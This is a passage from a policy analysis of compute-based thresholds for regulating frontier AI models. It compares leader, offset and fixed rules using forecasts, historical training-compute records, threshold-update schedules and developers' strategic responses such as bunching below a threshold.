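The number of models the offset rule covers hardly depends on the amount of compute. If Elm's 10^27 FLOP is 16% of all the compute that went into released models that year, the total is about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and 90% of it, or 5.6 × 10^27, goes to models between 10^26 and 10^27. If those models' sizes are also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 as between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, the average model in the range has 39% of Elm's compute, or 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 5.6 × 10^27 by 3.9 × 10^26 gives about 14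 models.

For any offset factor k and largest-model share s, the same reasoning gives:

N ≈ ln(k)/s

N is the number of new models a year within a factor k of the largest, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a factor of ten, N is about 2.3/s, so a share s of 0.16 gives about 14 models, 0.05 gives 46, and 0.5 gives 5. The formula doesn't include growth because if every run becomes 4.5 times larger, the total compute and the average compute per model grow by the same factor, and N doesn't change.

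This approximation comes very close to the simulation. With the median share of 0.16, it gives 7, 14 and 22 models for the three offsets in the table. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the shares that Kumar and Manning drew are about 0.07 and 0.37. For those shares, the formula gives roughly 34 and 6 models, which almost exactly matches their 90% range. Nearly all the uncertainty in their offset forecast therefore comes from uncertainty about the share.

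In a worked example in the paper's appendix, the rule covers 56 models at a share of 0.05 and 5 at a share of 0.5. The formula gives 46 models at 0.05. The example's count is higher because it uses the geometric mean of each size range as the average model size, which is 32% of the largest model in the range, while the formula uses 39%.

The offset rule's coverage depends on how concentrated the market is. A share of 0.5 allows at most two models of the largest size in a year, while a share of 0.05 allows at most twenty. The market of five hypothetical models is extremely concentrated, with Elm using 53% of the compute. For this market, the formula gives about four models within a factor of ten of the largest, and the actual number is three.

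The median count stays steady from 2025 to 2028 mostly because the simulation assumes the same distribution for the largest model's share of total compute in each of those years. If more companies start training at the largest scale, that share will fall and the rule will cover more models. Kumar and Manning's figures for 2024 show how large the effect can be. They put that year's largest run at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, below the previous year's Gemini Ultra, although total compute had kept growing. The median count for 2024 was 31, twice the figure for later years.

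Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lets the count change over time. Since 2010, a median of 3 new models a year have used more than a tenth of the record's compute, and that number has grown by about 11% a year. Continuing the trend gives about 9 models in 2028 and 11 in 2030. Epoch's other scenarios for 2030 range from 3 models, if only one or two developers keep investing at the largest scale, to 56, if investment booms and spreads. In the median scenario, all the year's training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest run. The largest run's share is therefore about 0.2, for which the formula gives 11 or 12 models.

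The two forecasts therefore differ mainly in how concentrated they expect training to be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which it describes as not dominant, used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. This is weak evidence about how concentrated training is, because the estimate covers compute used for all purposes, and a company with that share could still use a large part of one year's training compute on a single model.

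### Checking the forecast against real counts

To test the simulation, Kumar and Manning ran it for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with Epoch's list. For models within a factor of ten of the largest run, the results were:

| Year | Actual number | Median prediction | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 12 | 5–24 |
| 2021 | 19 | 9 | 5–34 |
| 2022 | 16 | 9 | 4–28 |
| 2023 | 11 | 9 | 5–35 |

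Every actual number falls within its range, and Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence for their forecast. The evidence seems weaker than that, because they had fitted the simulation to the same data, from 2017 to 2023, and because the ranges are so wide that a miss would have been surprising. In 2021 the actual number was more than twice the median, a difference that would matter a great deal to a regulator hiring staff.

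The test also used a different assumption about concentration from the forecast. For past years, the simulation drew the share evenly between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 28%. For future years, Kumar and Manning favoured smaller shares because they expected more developers to reach the frontier. Without that change, the forecast would probably have been 8 or 9 models a year instead of 14 to 16, based on the formula. The change brought the forecast closer to the actual average of 13 for 2020 to 2023, but it was still a judgement about the future.

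The formula is reasonably accurate when given the actual shares. It gives 5 models for 2020, 15 for 2022 and 6 for 2023, when the largest-model share was 37%. The real counts were 7, 16 and 11. One likely reason these estimates are low is that Kumar and Manning measure distance from the largest run to date, so a model that came out before the year's biggest run was compared with a smaller one.

Epoch AI's own forecasting method has passed a stricter test, though only for fixed thresholds. When Epoch fitted it to data up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models above four thresholds in 2024 were off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5 on average.

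Both forecasts are too low, especially for small models, because they count only models that Epoch considers notable. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but considered only 156 of them notable. Models within a factor of ten of the record nearly always count as notable, if only because they cost so much, so this bias affects the offset rule less than it affects a fixed threshold that has fallen far below the record.

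Secrecy is a bigger problem among the largest models, and it can make counts too low. In 2023, Epoch had training-compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models, and leading companies have tended to publish fewer details since. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning may overcount, because they include Chinese models that may never be available in Europe or America and video generators that the law might not treat as general-purpose.

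Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in the middle of 2025, plus 22 that it thought were smaller but couldn't rule out. The count of 33 is close to the midpoint of Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, which were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

The forecast for 10^26 FLOP was 7 models by the end of the year, with a range of 3 to 11. By July, Epoch had estimated that three models were above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 figure of 1.5 × 10^26 is speculative and may well be too high. For another eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch had estimated only that they were above 10^25.

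The same list allows a partial test of the offset forecast, which was 14 models for all of 2025. Five of the models announced in the first half of the year had at least a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute, and five more had no compute estimate. A midyear count of either 5 or 10 would be compatible with the forecast.

There seems to be no comparable public count for 2026. The forecast was that two models would have passed 10^27 FLOP by the end of the year, with a range of zero to five. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at half that level, so the known count is zero, the bottom of the forecast range.

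### How often the leader rule would cover a new model

The leader rule covers a model only if it sets a record, so concentration doesn't affect the count. The count depends on how fast the record grows and how large each step is. If the record grows by a factor of g each year and each new record is j times the last, there are ln(g)/ln(j) records a year. At the assumed growth of 4.5 times a year, there would be about 2.2 records a year if each doubled the last, or one a year if each were 4.5 times the last.

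Epoch AI's table of training clusters gives the following sequence since GPT-3:

| Published | Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 3.1 × 10^23 | starting point |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.8 times |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 times |
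| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 times |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 times |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7 times |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 times |

There were six new records in just over five years, or about 1.2 a year. A typical new record used 3.4 times as much compute as the one before it. If no larger run has finished since Grok 4, the rate up to December 2026 is slightly below one a year.

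The number of records depends on how small an increase counts as one. Minerva used slightly more training compute than PaLM, but Google made it by training PaLM further, so a rule that requires substantial new training would leave it out. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% above GPT-4's. Counting both gives eight records, or 1.6 a year. The table may also miss a record or two, because Epoch highlights models in it by the number of chips they used.

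Even the larger steps rest on uncertain estimates. *Compute-intensive models*, an earlier Epoch table, gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the Gemini Ultra figure speculative. It also puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make Grok 4's training compute only 9% higher.

On these figures, the leader rule would have covered no new model in 2024. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all came out in the fourteen months between Gemini Ultra and Grok 3, and Epoch's estimates put all four below the training-compute record. A regulator could run the leader rule with a handful of staff, but it would have had no duties to enforce against Anthropic or Meta, two of the best-known developers, because neither has set a record since 2020.

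### From models to developers

A regulator must deal with fewer companies than models. Epoch's 33 models from mid-2025 came from 12 developers, with eight from OpenAI, six from Google and five from Anthropic. Under the American laws, a developer writes one safety framework but must publish a report for each new model.

The next table applies each rule to that list as it stood just before Grok 4's release. Grok 3 was then the largest model, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP according to the list. In this table, the regulator applies the threshold to every existing model.

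| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Models with estimates at or above it | Including the eight without estimates, at most | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader rule | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offset rule, k = 3 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 | 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Offset rule, k = 10 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Offset rule, k = 30 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 19 | 27 | 9 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 2 | 10 | 2 to 4 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 25 | 33 | 12 |

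The leader row assumes that none of the eight models without an estimate is larger than Grok 3. With a factor of ten, the offset rule covers five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). It's unclear whether the rule covers 6 models or 14, but the number of developers is the same either way, because all eight models come from OpenAI and Google, which already have other models above the threshold. A regulator planning its staff may therefore know how many companies it will supervise long before it knows how many models.

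These are the models covered at one moment, whereas Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 are the new models in a year. The number covered at one moment depends on the yearly number and on how long each model stays above the threshold. At the assumed growth rate of 4.5 times a year, the record takes about 18 months to grow tenfold. A record-setting model would stay covered for those 18 months, and a model only just above the threshold would drop out almost at once. The average is about nine months, so 15 new models a year means that roughly 11 are covered at any time, provided that duties end when the threshold passes a model. Faster growth would shorten the nine months and so reduce this number, but it would not change the yearly count.

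The number of models a law covers also depends on how it counts variants. Epoch counts a base model and everything built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, are a single entry. A law that counted each release separately could cover several times as many models without covering any more developers. Neither forecast includes the number of developers, which Epoch names as a priority for further research.

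### A factor of 3, 10 or 30

The number of models covered grows with the logarithm of k, so widening the offset adds models slowly. At a share of 0.16, a factor of 3 covers about 7 new models a year, a factor of 10 about 14, and a factor of 30 about 21.

The factor also determines how far a developer can fall behind before the rule stops covering its new models. At the assumed growth rate, a factor of 3 corresponds to a lag of about 9 months, a factor of 10 to 18 months and a factor of 30 to 27 months. A model trained today with as much compute as last year's record would be a factor of 4.5 below the current record, so a rule with a factor of 10 or 30 would cover it, but a rule with a factor of 3 would not.

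A factor of 3 looks too narrow. Two of the six records since 2020 were at least seven times the one before, so both times the rule would have dropped the previous record-holder immediately. Even a good outside estimate of training compute can also be off by a factor of 3. In the mid-2025 list, the threshold is 1.53 × 10^26 FLOP and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, so Opus 4 falls just short. A factor of 3.2, or half an order of magnitude, would have covered it.

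A factor of 30 leaves much more room for errors and jumps, but it covers four more developers: ByteDance, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu. Its threshold in mid-2025 was only 1.5 times the European one, and experts disagree about whether models of that size still need special supervision. Forecasts are also less reliable this far below the record, because more of the models are missing from Epoch's list.

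On this evidence, a factor of ten is the most defensible of the three. It would have kept the previous record-holder covered after every jump since 2020, and would still have applied to only five developers in mid-2025. A regulator that wanted only a predictable workload could instead fix the number of models covered. Epoch AI's database similarly defines a "frontier" model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released.

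Kumar and Manning write that a steady count of covered models may suit the bodies that enforce the rules, but that the case for an offset threshold also depends on whether a model's risk comes from its closeness to the frontier or from its absolute amount of compute. If the risk comes from absolute compute, the number of models that need watching grows every year, and a rule that holds the count steady will miss more of them.

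## What happens to the line between updates, after a jump and in a stall

The leader rule and the offset rule define a threshold for every moment, but a regulator has to collect figures, check them and publish a number, so in practice the threshold stays fixed between calculations while the largest run may keep growing. How much that matters depends on how often the regulator recalculates and how unevenly the record grows.

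### How far the threshold drifts

Suppose the regulator sets the offset threshold at 10^26 FLOP on 1 January, when the record is Elm's 10^27, and the record then grows smoothly at the assumed 4.5 times a year. After a fraction y of a year, the distance between the two is no longer a factor of 10 but:

k(y) = 10 × 4.5^y

Kumar and Manning use a three-month schedule in their example of a moving threshold. The factor rises from 10 to about 15 over three months, and to 45 over a year.

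| Update schedule | Factor just before the next update | New models covered a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 10 | 14 |
| Quarterly | 15 | 16 |
| Annual | 45 | 19 |

The last column uses the approximation N ≈ ln(k)/s with a largest-model share of 0.16, averaged over the time between updates. Annual updates add about five models a year, all smaller than those the rule is meant to cover. This makes extra work for the regulator and some developers, but every model the rule is meant to cover remains covered. A regulator that wanted the factor to average ten could start each year at 4.7 and let it rise to 21.

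Annual updates change the leader rule more. Its threshold stays at last January's record, so the law covers every model that passes that record during the year, roughly five instead of one or two. The rule then works like a narrow offset rule. This is arguably an improvement, because the second developer to pass last year's record is also covered.

Record training compute has grown unevenly, however. Only six of the 25 full quarters from July 2020 to September 2026 had a known new record, so a quarterly update would have left the threshold unchanged in the other 19. The next table applies an annual offset rule to those records, using publication dates because completion dates are mostly unknown.

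| Year | Threshold on 1 January (FLOP) | Largest known run by year's end (FLOP) | Factor by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8.6 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 29 |
| 2023 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 200 |
| 2024 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 100 |
| 2026 (to early December) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10 |

The smooth calculation gives a factor of 45 every December. The actual factor would have been 10 in two of the five years and at least 100 in two others. Quarterly updates would have shortened the wide gaps. GPT-4, for example, came out in mid-March 2023 with 84 times the threshold compute then in force, but the threshold would have caught up on 1 April.

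### After a jump

Suppose a developer completes a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, five times as large as Elm's. At the next update, the offset threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26. Cedar, at 2 × 10^26, falls below the new threshold, while Dogwood and Elm remain above it.

In a larger market, a jump of this size would drop nearly all covered models from the rule, because most of them are close to the threshold. Of the roughly 11 models covered at any time, only those within a factor of two of the old record would remain. Developers would produce about four such models a year, and at the assumed growth rate each would stay that close to the record for less than three months on average, so there would be about one at any time. The number of covered models would therefore fall from 11 to two, the one that remained and the new record-holder, then rise again as other developers caught up.

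Something similar would have happened in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. On Epoch AI's list, it used about nine times as much compute as the previous record-holder, Gemini Ultra, so the offset threshold would have risen from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has compute estimates for 18 that came out before Grok 3, and only Gemini Ultra would have stayed covered. With Epoch's other estimate for Grok 3, 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, another four would have stayed covered, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A difference of about 30% between two estimates of Grok 3's training compute would therefore have determined whether the law still applied to two of the most widely used models of the time.

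A bigger jump is possible. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that by the end of 2027 one Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to complete over 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a single run using that whole site for three months would use about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, 28 times as much as the largest known run.

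Owning the chips doesn't guarantee such a run. SpaceX, which now develops Grok, tried to link three data-centre campuses into one training cluster. According to Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1 jer nije mogao riješiti probleme*, a Croatian report that draws on Bloomberg and The Information, delays between the sites and a mixture of old and new chips slowed the system. The report says the chips ran at around 11% of their top speed, compared with 40% at rival laboratories. At 11%, a run would take more than three and a half times as long as it would on the same chips at 40%. SpaceX leased the oldest site, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

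A jump can also come from disclosure alone. If a company revealed that it had completed a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, a regulator working from public estimates would raise the threshold tenfold at once.

### In a stall

When nobody sets a new record, the threshold doesn't move, so no model falls below it. If 11 models were covered at the start, the usual 15 or so new ones would bring the total to about 26 after a year, unless developers withdrew some. The increase would probably be larger, because the followers' budgets keep growing and more of their models pass the threshold. Kumar and Manning's simulation produced 31 new models for 2024, when the largest run fell short of the previous record. That many would bring the total to 42.

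During a stall, the offset rule acts like a fixed threshold, so the workload grows, which the rule was meant to prevent. This may benefit safety. If the record grows as usual, the rule doesn't cover a model that matches Elm a year later with a sixth of the compute, but in a stall the threshold stays at 10^26 and the rule covers that model.

The leader rule has the reverse problem. It still covers the old record-holder, while any number of developers can train models at 95% of its size without passing the threshold.

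### A retreat: GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In a retreat, developers go back to smaller runs. The record can't fall, so the threshold stays at a level that suited the earlier models. If every developer after Elm trained at around 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the offset rule would cover no new models, and the regulator would supervise only three old ones.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had previously raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, and *Transformer* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because it was running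 more experiments.

Epoch's main explanation is that the later stages of training had become a much better use of compute. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the later stages. From around September 2024, researchers could gain at least as much from tripling the compute for the later stages as from tripling the compute for pre-training. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while the cost of the later stages stays at $2 million.

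According to Epoch, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because that would have taken more time, experiments and training data than it had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

A shortage of chips also contributed. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI had already needed several clusters to train GPT-4.5, according to remarks by its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*.

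OpenAI's retreat wouldn't have stopped the threshold from rising, because GPT-4.5 doesn't seem to have held the record. Epoch's list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a low-precision estimate that may be much too small, and Grok 3 had come out ten days earlier with several times as much. Grok 4 then raised the record to 5 × 10^26 a month before GPT-5 came out, which puts the offset threshold at 5 × 10^25. Epoch says most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times GPT-4's compute. Many of the leading models would therefore have been just above the threshold or below it, and outsiders can't tell which side GPT-5 would have been on.

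Epoch expected the retreat to be short and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under the GPT-6 name without publishing their compute, but it has published their loss after pre-training (lower loss means better prediction). According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, the loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model, with a steep acceleration in 2026 that OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives 0.876 for GPT-4.5. Pre-training is clearly improving again, but better methods lower the loss too, not just more compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the loss plotted against training FLOP, and a regulator would need that chart.

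Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. Nothing public contradicts You's prediction that no new pre-training run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, nearly a year and a half after its release. A regulator relying on public estimates would have left the offset threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP throughout that time, and some of Anthropic's newest models would probably have fallen below it.

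### When to decide whether a model is covered

Because training takes months, the threshold can move while a run is under way. Epoch AI finds that leading developers' training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027, and thinks that longer ones wouldn't make economic sense. At the assumed growth rate, the record would grow by a factor of 3.1 in nine months. The next table adds three months between the end of training and release, and assumes continuous updates to the threshold.

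| Planned compute (FLOP) | At the start of training (threshold 10^26) | At the end of training (3.1 × 10^26) | At release (4.5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | covered | no | no |
| 4 × 10^26 | covered | covered | no |
| 6 × 10^26 | covered | covered | covered |

If the law applies the threshold in force when training starts, a developer can compare its plan with a published number and know its duties before it buys computing time. The duties can also begin early enough to include protection against theft during training. The drawback is that the law covers some models that are well behind the record by the time anybody uses them.

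If developers decide whether the threshold applies at the end of training, they know exactly how much compute they used. But a company planning a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP would have to guess whether a rival would finish one larger than 4 × 10^27 in the meantime. Under continuous updates, a nine-month run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that started in January 2025 would have been six times the offset threshold at the start and three-fifths of it at the end, because the releases of Grok 3 and Grok 4 raised the threshold.

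However, as long as the threshold never falls, this uncertainty doesn't catch developers unprepared. A developer that starts below the threshold can gain duties only by enlarging its own run. A developer that starts above it can prepare to comply, though it will have wasted some money if the duties turn out not to apply.

Release is the natural date to set a model's status for duties that arise only then, such as publishing a report on a new model. It is too late for duties that should be met during training, and a model that a company keeps for internal use would never get a status.

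The start of training is therefore the best date for most duties, but it is hard to verify. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. If the threshold were updated every 1 January, a postponement like that could make a run subject to a much higher threshold, even if the company had other reasons for it. Developers could file a dated notice of each large run with its planned compute, then report the compute actually used when the run ended. The regulator would compare that final figure with the threshold on the starting date, so a run that grew past the threshold after the notice would still be covered.

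The law must also specify whether a model can stop being covered. Epoch's "frontier" label is permanent, since it depends only on a model's rank when it came out. If legal status were permanent too, Grok 3's jump would have left all 18 earlier models covered and raised the threshold only for new ones. The regulator's list would then grow by about 15 models a year until developers began to retire them.

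### Ways to smooth the threshold

A rolling maximum replaces the all-time record with the largest run of the past 12 or 24 months. It is designed for periods when the largest training runs get smaller. If Elm's successors used only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the offset threshold would fall from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25 once Elm's run fell outside the window, and the rule would cover current models again.

A 12-month window looks too short, because the gap between known records has exceeded a year three times since 2020. Gemini Ultra would have left the window in December 2024. The threshold would then have fallen by about a quarter, to follow the largest runs of the preceding year, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Two months later, Grok 3 would have raised it twelvefold instead of ninefold. In a stall, a short window lowers the threshold while the number of covered models is already rising. A developer who starts below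 the threshold is then no longer guaranteed to stay free of duties, unless the law fixes status at the start of training. A 24-month window would have changed nothing so far, but it would remove Grok 4 in July 2027 if no larger run had replaced it.

Averaging the record over the past year spreads a jump across several updates. With quarterly updates and a geometric average, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, the fivefold jump would raise the threshold from 10^26 to 1.5, 2.2, 3.3 and finally 5 × 10^26. Cedar would drop out at the second update instead of the first. But the average always trails a growing record. If the record grows 4.5-fold a year, the average lags by about six months, so a nominal factor of 10 is really 21, and the regulator would have to set it at 4.7 to get 10. Averaging doesn't lower the threshold in a retreat, because the record never falls.

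A cap limits how much the threshold can rise in a year. It has to be above the normal growth of the record, or the threshold falls further behind every year. If the cap were threefold and the record grew 4.5-fold a year, the gap between them would widen from a factor of 10 to a factor of 34 in three years. Epoch AI recommends four to five times a year as the baseline for growth in training compute, so a fivefold cap is a reasonable test. Without a cap, the annual offset threshold would have risen 20-fold in January 2024 and 10-fold in 2026, with no change in 2025 or, if nobody discloses a larger run this month, in 2027. With a fivefold cap, it would have risen 5-fold, 4-fold, 5-fold and 2-fold in those four years. It would have ended at the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would have caught up in the years without a new record. The cap would also limit the damage from one bad estimate, since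 the regulator would have a year to correct it before the threshold rose again.

Advance notice means publishing a new threshold some months before it takes effect, which the law may require anyway. It gives developers time to plan, but it postpones a jump without making it smaller. It also adds to the drift. With 12 months' notice, an annual threshold would take effect when the real factor was already 45, and the factor would reach about 200 by the end of the year. Fixing status at the start of training gives developers most of the same certainty without the delay.

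| Remedy | After a jump | In a stall | In a retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling maximum, 12 months | can make the jump larger | lowers the threshold and adds to the workload | restores coverage after a year |
| Rolling maximum, 24 months | little effect | no effect for two years | restores coverage after two years |
| Average over 12 months | spreads the rise over a year | threshold rises for up to a year, then stops | no effect |
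| Cap of five times a year | spreads a large rise over several years | lets a capped threshold catch up | no effect |
| Twelve months' notice | delays the whole rise | no lasting effect | delays any fall |

The cap does best on the known record, and it works well with annual updates and a 24-month window. None of these remedies solves the problem of a long stall, in which the number of covered models climbs because other developers really are catching up with the largest run. The regulator can reduce that number only by choosing a smaller factor or covering a fixed number of models.

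## How developers would respond to each rule

A legal threshold can change how large developers make their training runs. Under a fixed threshold, a developer that trains a smaller model to avoid the duties does not change the threshold for others. Under the leader rule or the offset rule, a developer that sets a new record for training compute moves the threshold for the whole industry, so it may want to set or avoid a record for reasons unrelated to the model itself.

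### Bunching below a fixed threshold

Firms gather just below a legal line when crossing it would hurt them more than it would help. Economists call this bunching. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes a kink, where the slope of the available choices changes, from a notch, where the level changes. An income-tax bracket is a kink, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. A training-compute threshold is a notch, because one extra operation brings all the duties at once.

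French labour law requires firms with at least 50 employees to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the government detailed information on their staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, while the United States has no such bulge. In their model, the least productive firms would stay small anyway, and the most productive grow past 50 and bear the cost of the rules. Firms in between would have grown to 50 or somewhat more, but stop at 49. They estimate from the gap between the actual and expected numbers of firms of each size that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. A regulator with confidential reports of training compute could estimate the cost of AI duties in a similar way,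 without adding up each developer's compliance expenses.

A developer planning a run slightly above a compute threshold faces the same choice. Near the ideal size for a run, a small cut costs very little, because the last bit of compute was barely worth its price. A larger cut costs disproportionately more. One simple way to write this is:

loss = B × (log₂(ideal size / actual size))²

Let B be the developer's loss from training at half the ideal size, and K the cost of complying with the law. The developer trims its run to just below the threshold whenever the loss from trimming is smaller than K, which happens when the ideal size is less than 2^√(K/B) times the threshold. If B is $100 million for a run of about 10^26 FLOP and K is $4 million, any developer with an ideal run up to 15% above the threshold would stop just below it. If K were $25 million, the range would widen to 41%.

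Cohere warned that thresholds could lead developers to game them instead of addressing risks. There is little public evidence of this so far. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, but IT之家 reports that many were far below that threshold. A developer gaming the threshold would have kept its models just under it, so more efficient training is a likelier explanation.

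### When it pays to come second

Under the leader rule, the threshold is the most compute used to train any model so far. Suppose the record is 10^27 FLOP, set by a third company's model, Elm, and two developers are each deciding whether to train a larger model or stop just short of Elm's compute. Leading is worth V more than being a close second, after paying for the extra compute, and complying with the law costs K. If both try to beat Elm, each has an even chance of finishing ahead, and only the winner has duties under the law.

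| | B pushes | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A pushes | each gets (V − K)/2 on average | A gets V − K, B gets 0 |
| A holds | A gets 0, B gets V − K | each gets 0 |

If V is greater than K, each developer does better by pushing, whatever the other does. The rule then works as a charge on the winner. If V is $3 billion and K is $10 million, the charge reduces the value of winning by a third of one percent, which would hardly slow anyone down.

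If K is greater than V, each developer prefers to hold. The record stays at 10^27 FLOP, and two new models practically the same size as Elm have no duties.

V depends on how far past the record a developer would go if there were no law. At this scale, a reasonable B might be $1 billion, ten times the figure for a run a tenth as large. The typical record since 2020 used 3.4 times as much compute as the one before. With that B, stopping just short of the old record would have cost about $3.1 billion, easily more than the cost of writing reports. For a run only 5% larger than the record, V is about $5 million, so even modest duties could make it worth trimming the run to stay below the record. The leader rule would therefore take much lighter duties to discourage small records than large ones.

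A larger run may also be less useful than its developer hoped. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. A company that can lead the market without the largest run loses little by coming second in compute, and the leader rule would not cover it if it did.

The game so far leaves out the fear of falling behind. Suppose a developer also loses L if its rival takes the lead, and V is $300 million, L is $500 million and K is $400 million. If the rival holds, the developer would lose $100 million by pushing, so it does better to hold. If the rival pushes, the developer loses $500 million by holding but $300 million on average by pushing, so it does better to push. It is therefore stable for both to hold or for both to push, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The same is true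 whenever K is between V and V + L.

The leader rule deters challengers more than the company that holds the record. Elm's developer already has duties for Elm, and if it trains the next record-holder itself, those duties pass to the new model. If a challenger trains it instead, the challenger takes on the duties for the first time and relieves Elm's developer of them.

Developers could escape the leader rule more easily by underreporting a run's compute than by trimming the run. If the rule allowed a 30% margin of error, as the European Commission does, a developer with a run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP could report 8.4 × 10^26 and appear to be behind Elm. Developers would benefit from such an error whenever the top few runs are close in size.

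### Pressure near one-tenth of the frontier

Under the offset rule, Elm's developer can't avoid the duties by training the second-largest model. To get below the threshold, it would have to cut its training compute tenfold, which would cost it about $11 billion on the same formula. It will almost certainly accept the duties and train the model it wants.

Only developers near 10^26 FLOP have a real choice. They can trim their training runs to stay below the threshold, as they would under a fixed one, but they have less reason to if duties end once the moving threshold passes a model. At the assumed growth rate of 4.5 times a year, the threshold passes a model of 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so trimming that model by 15% avoids only a month of monitoring and incident reporting. Trimming still avoids all pre-release duties, and if the law makes a model's status permanent, the incentive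 to trim is as strong as under a fixed threshold.

Waiting is another option, which a fixed threshold doesn't offer. A developer that wants to train a model c times the size of the threshold can wait until the threshold reaches it:

waiting time in years = ln(c)/ln(4.5)

For a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the delay would be about five and a half months. Few companies would hold back a product that long to avoid a report. Waiting a few weeks for a scheduled update is much more plausible, particularly if it raises the threshold by a year's growth at once.

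A new training-compute record helps the developers behind the leader, who didn't pay for it. If Elm's developer trains a model with 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and Cedar's developer no longer has duties for Cedar. Elm's developer might prefer to delay a record to keep its rivals under regulation, but the benefit would be small because those rivals would be about 18 months behind, and it would be giving up a better model of its own.

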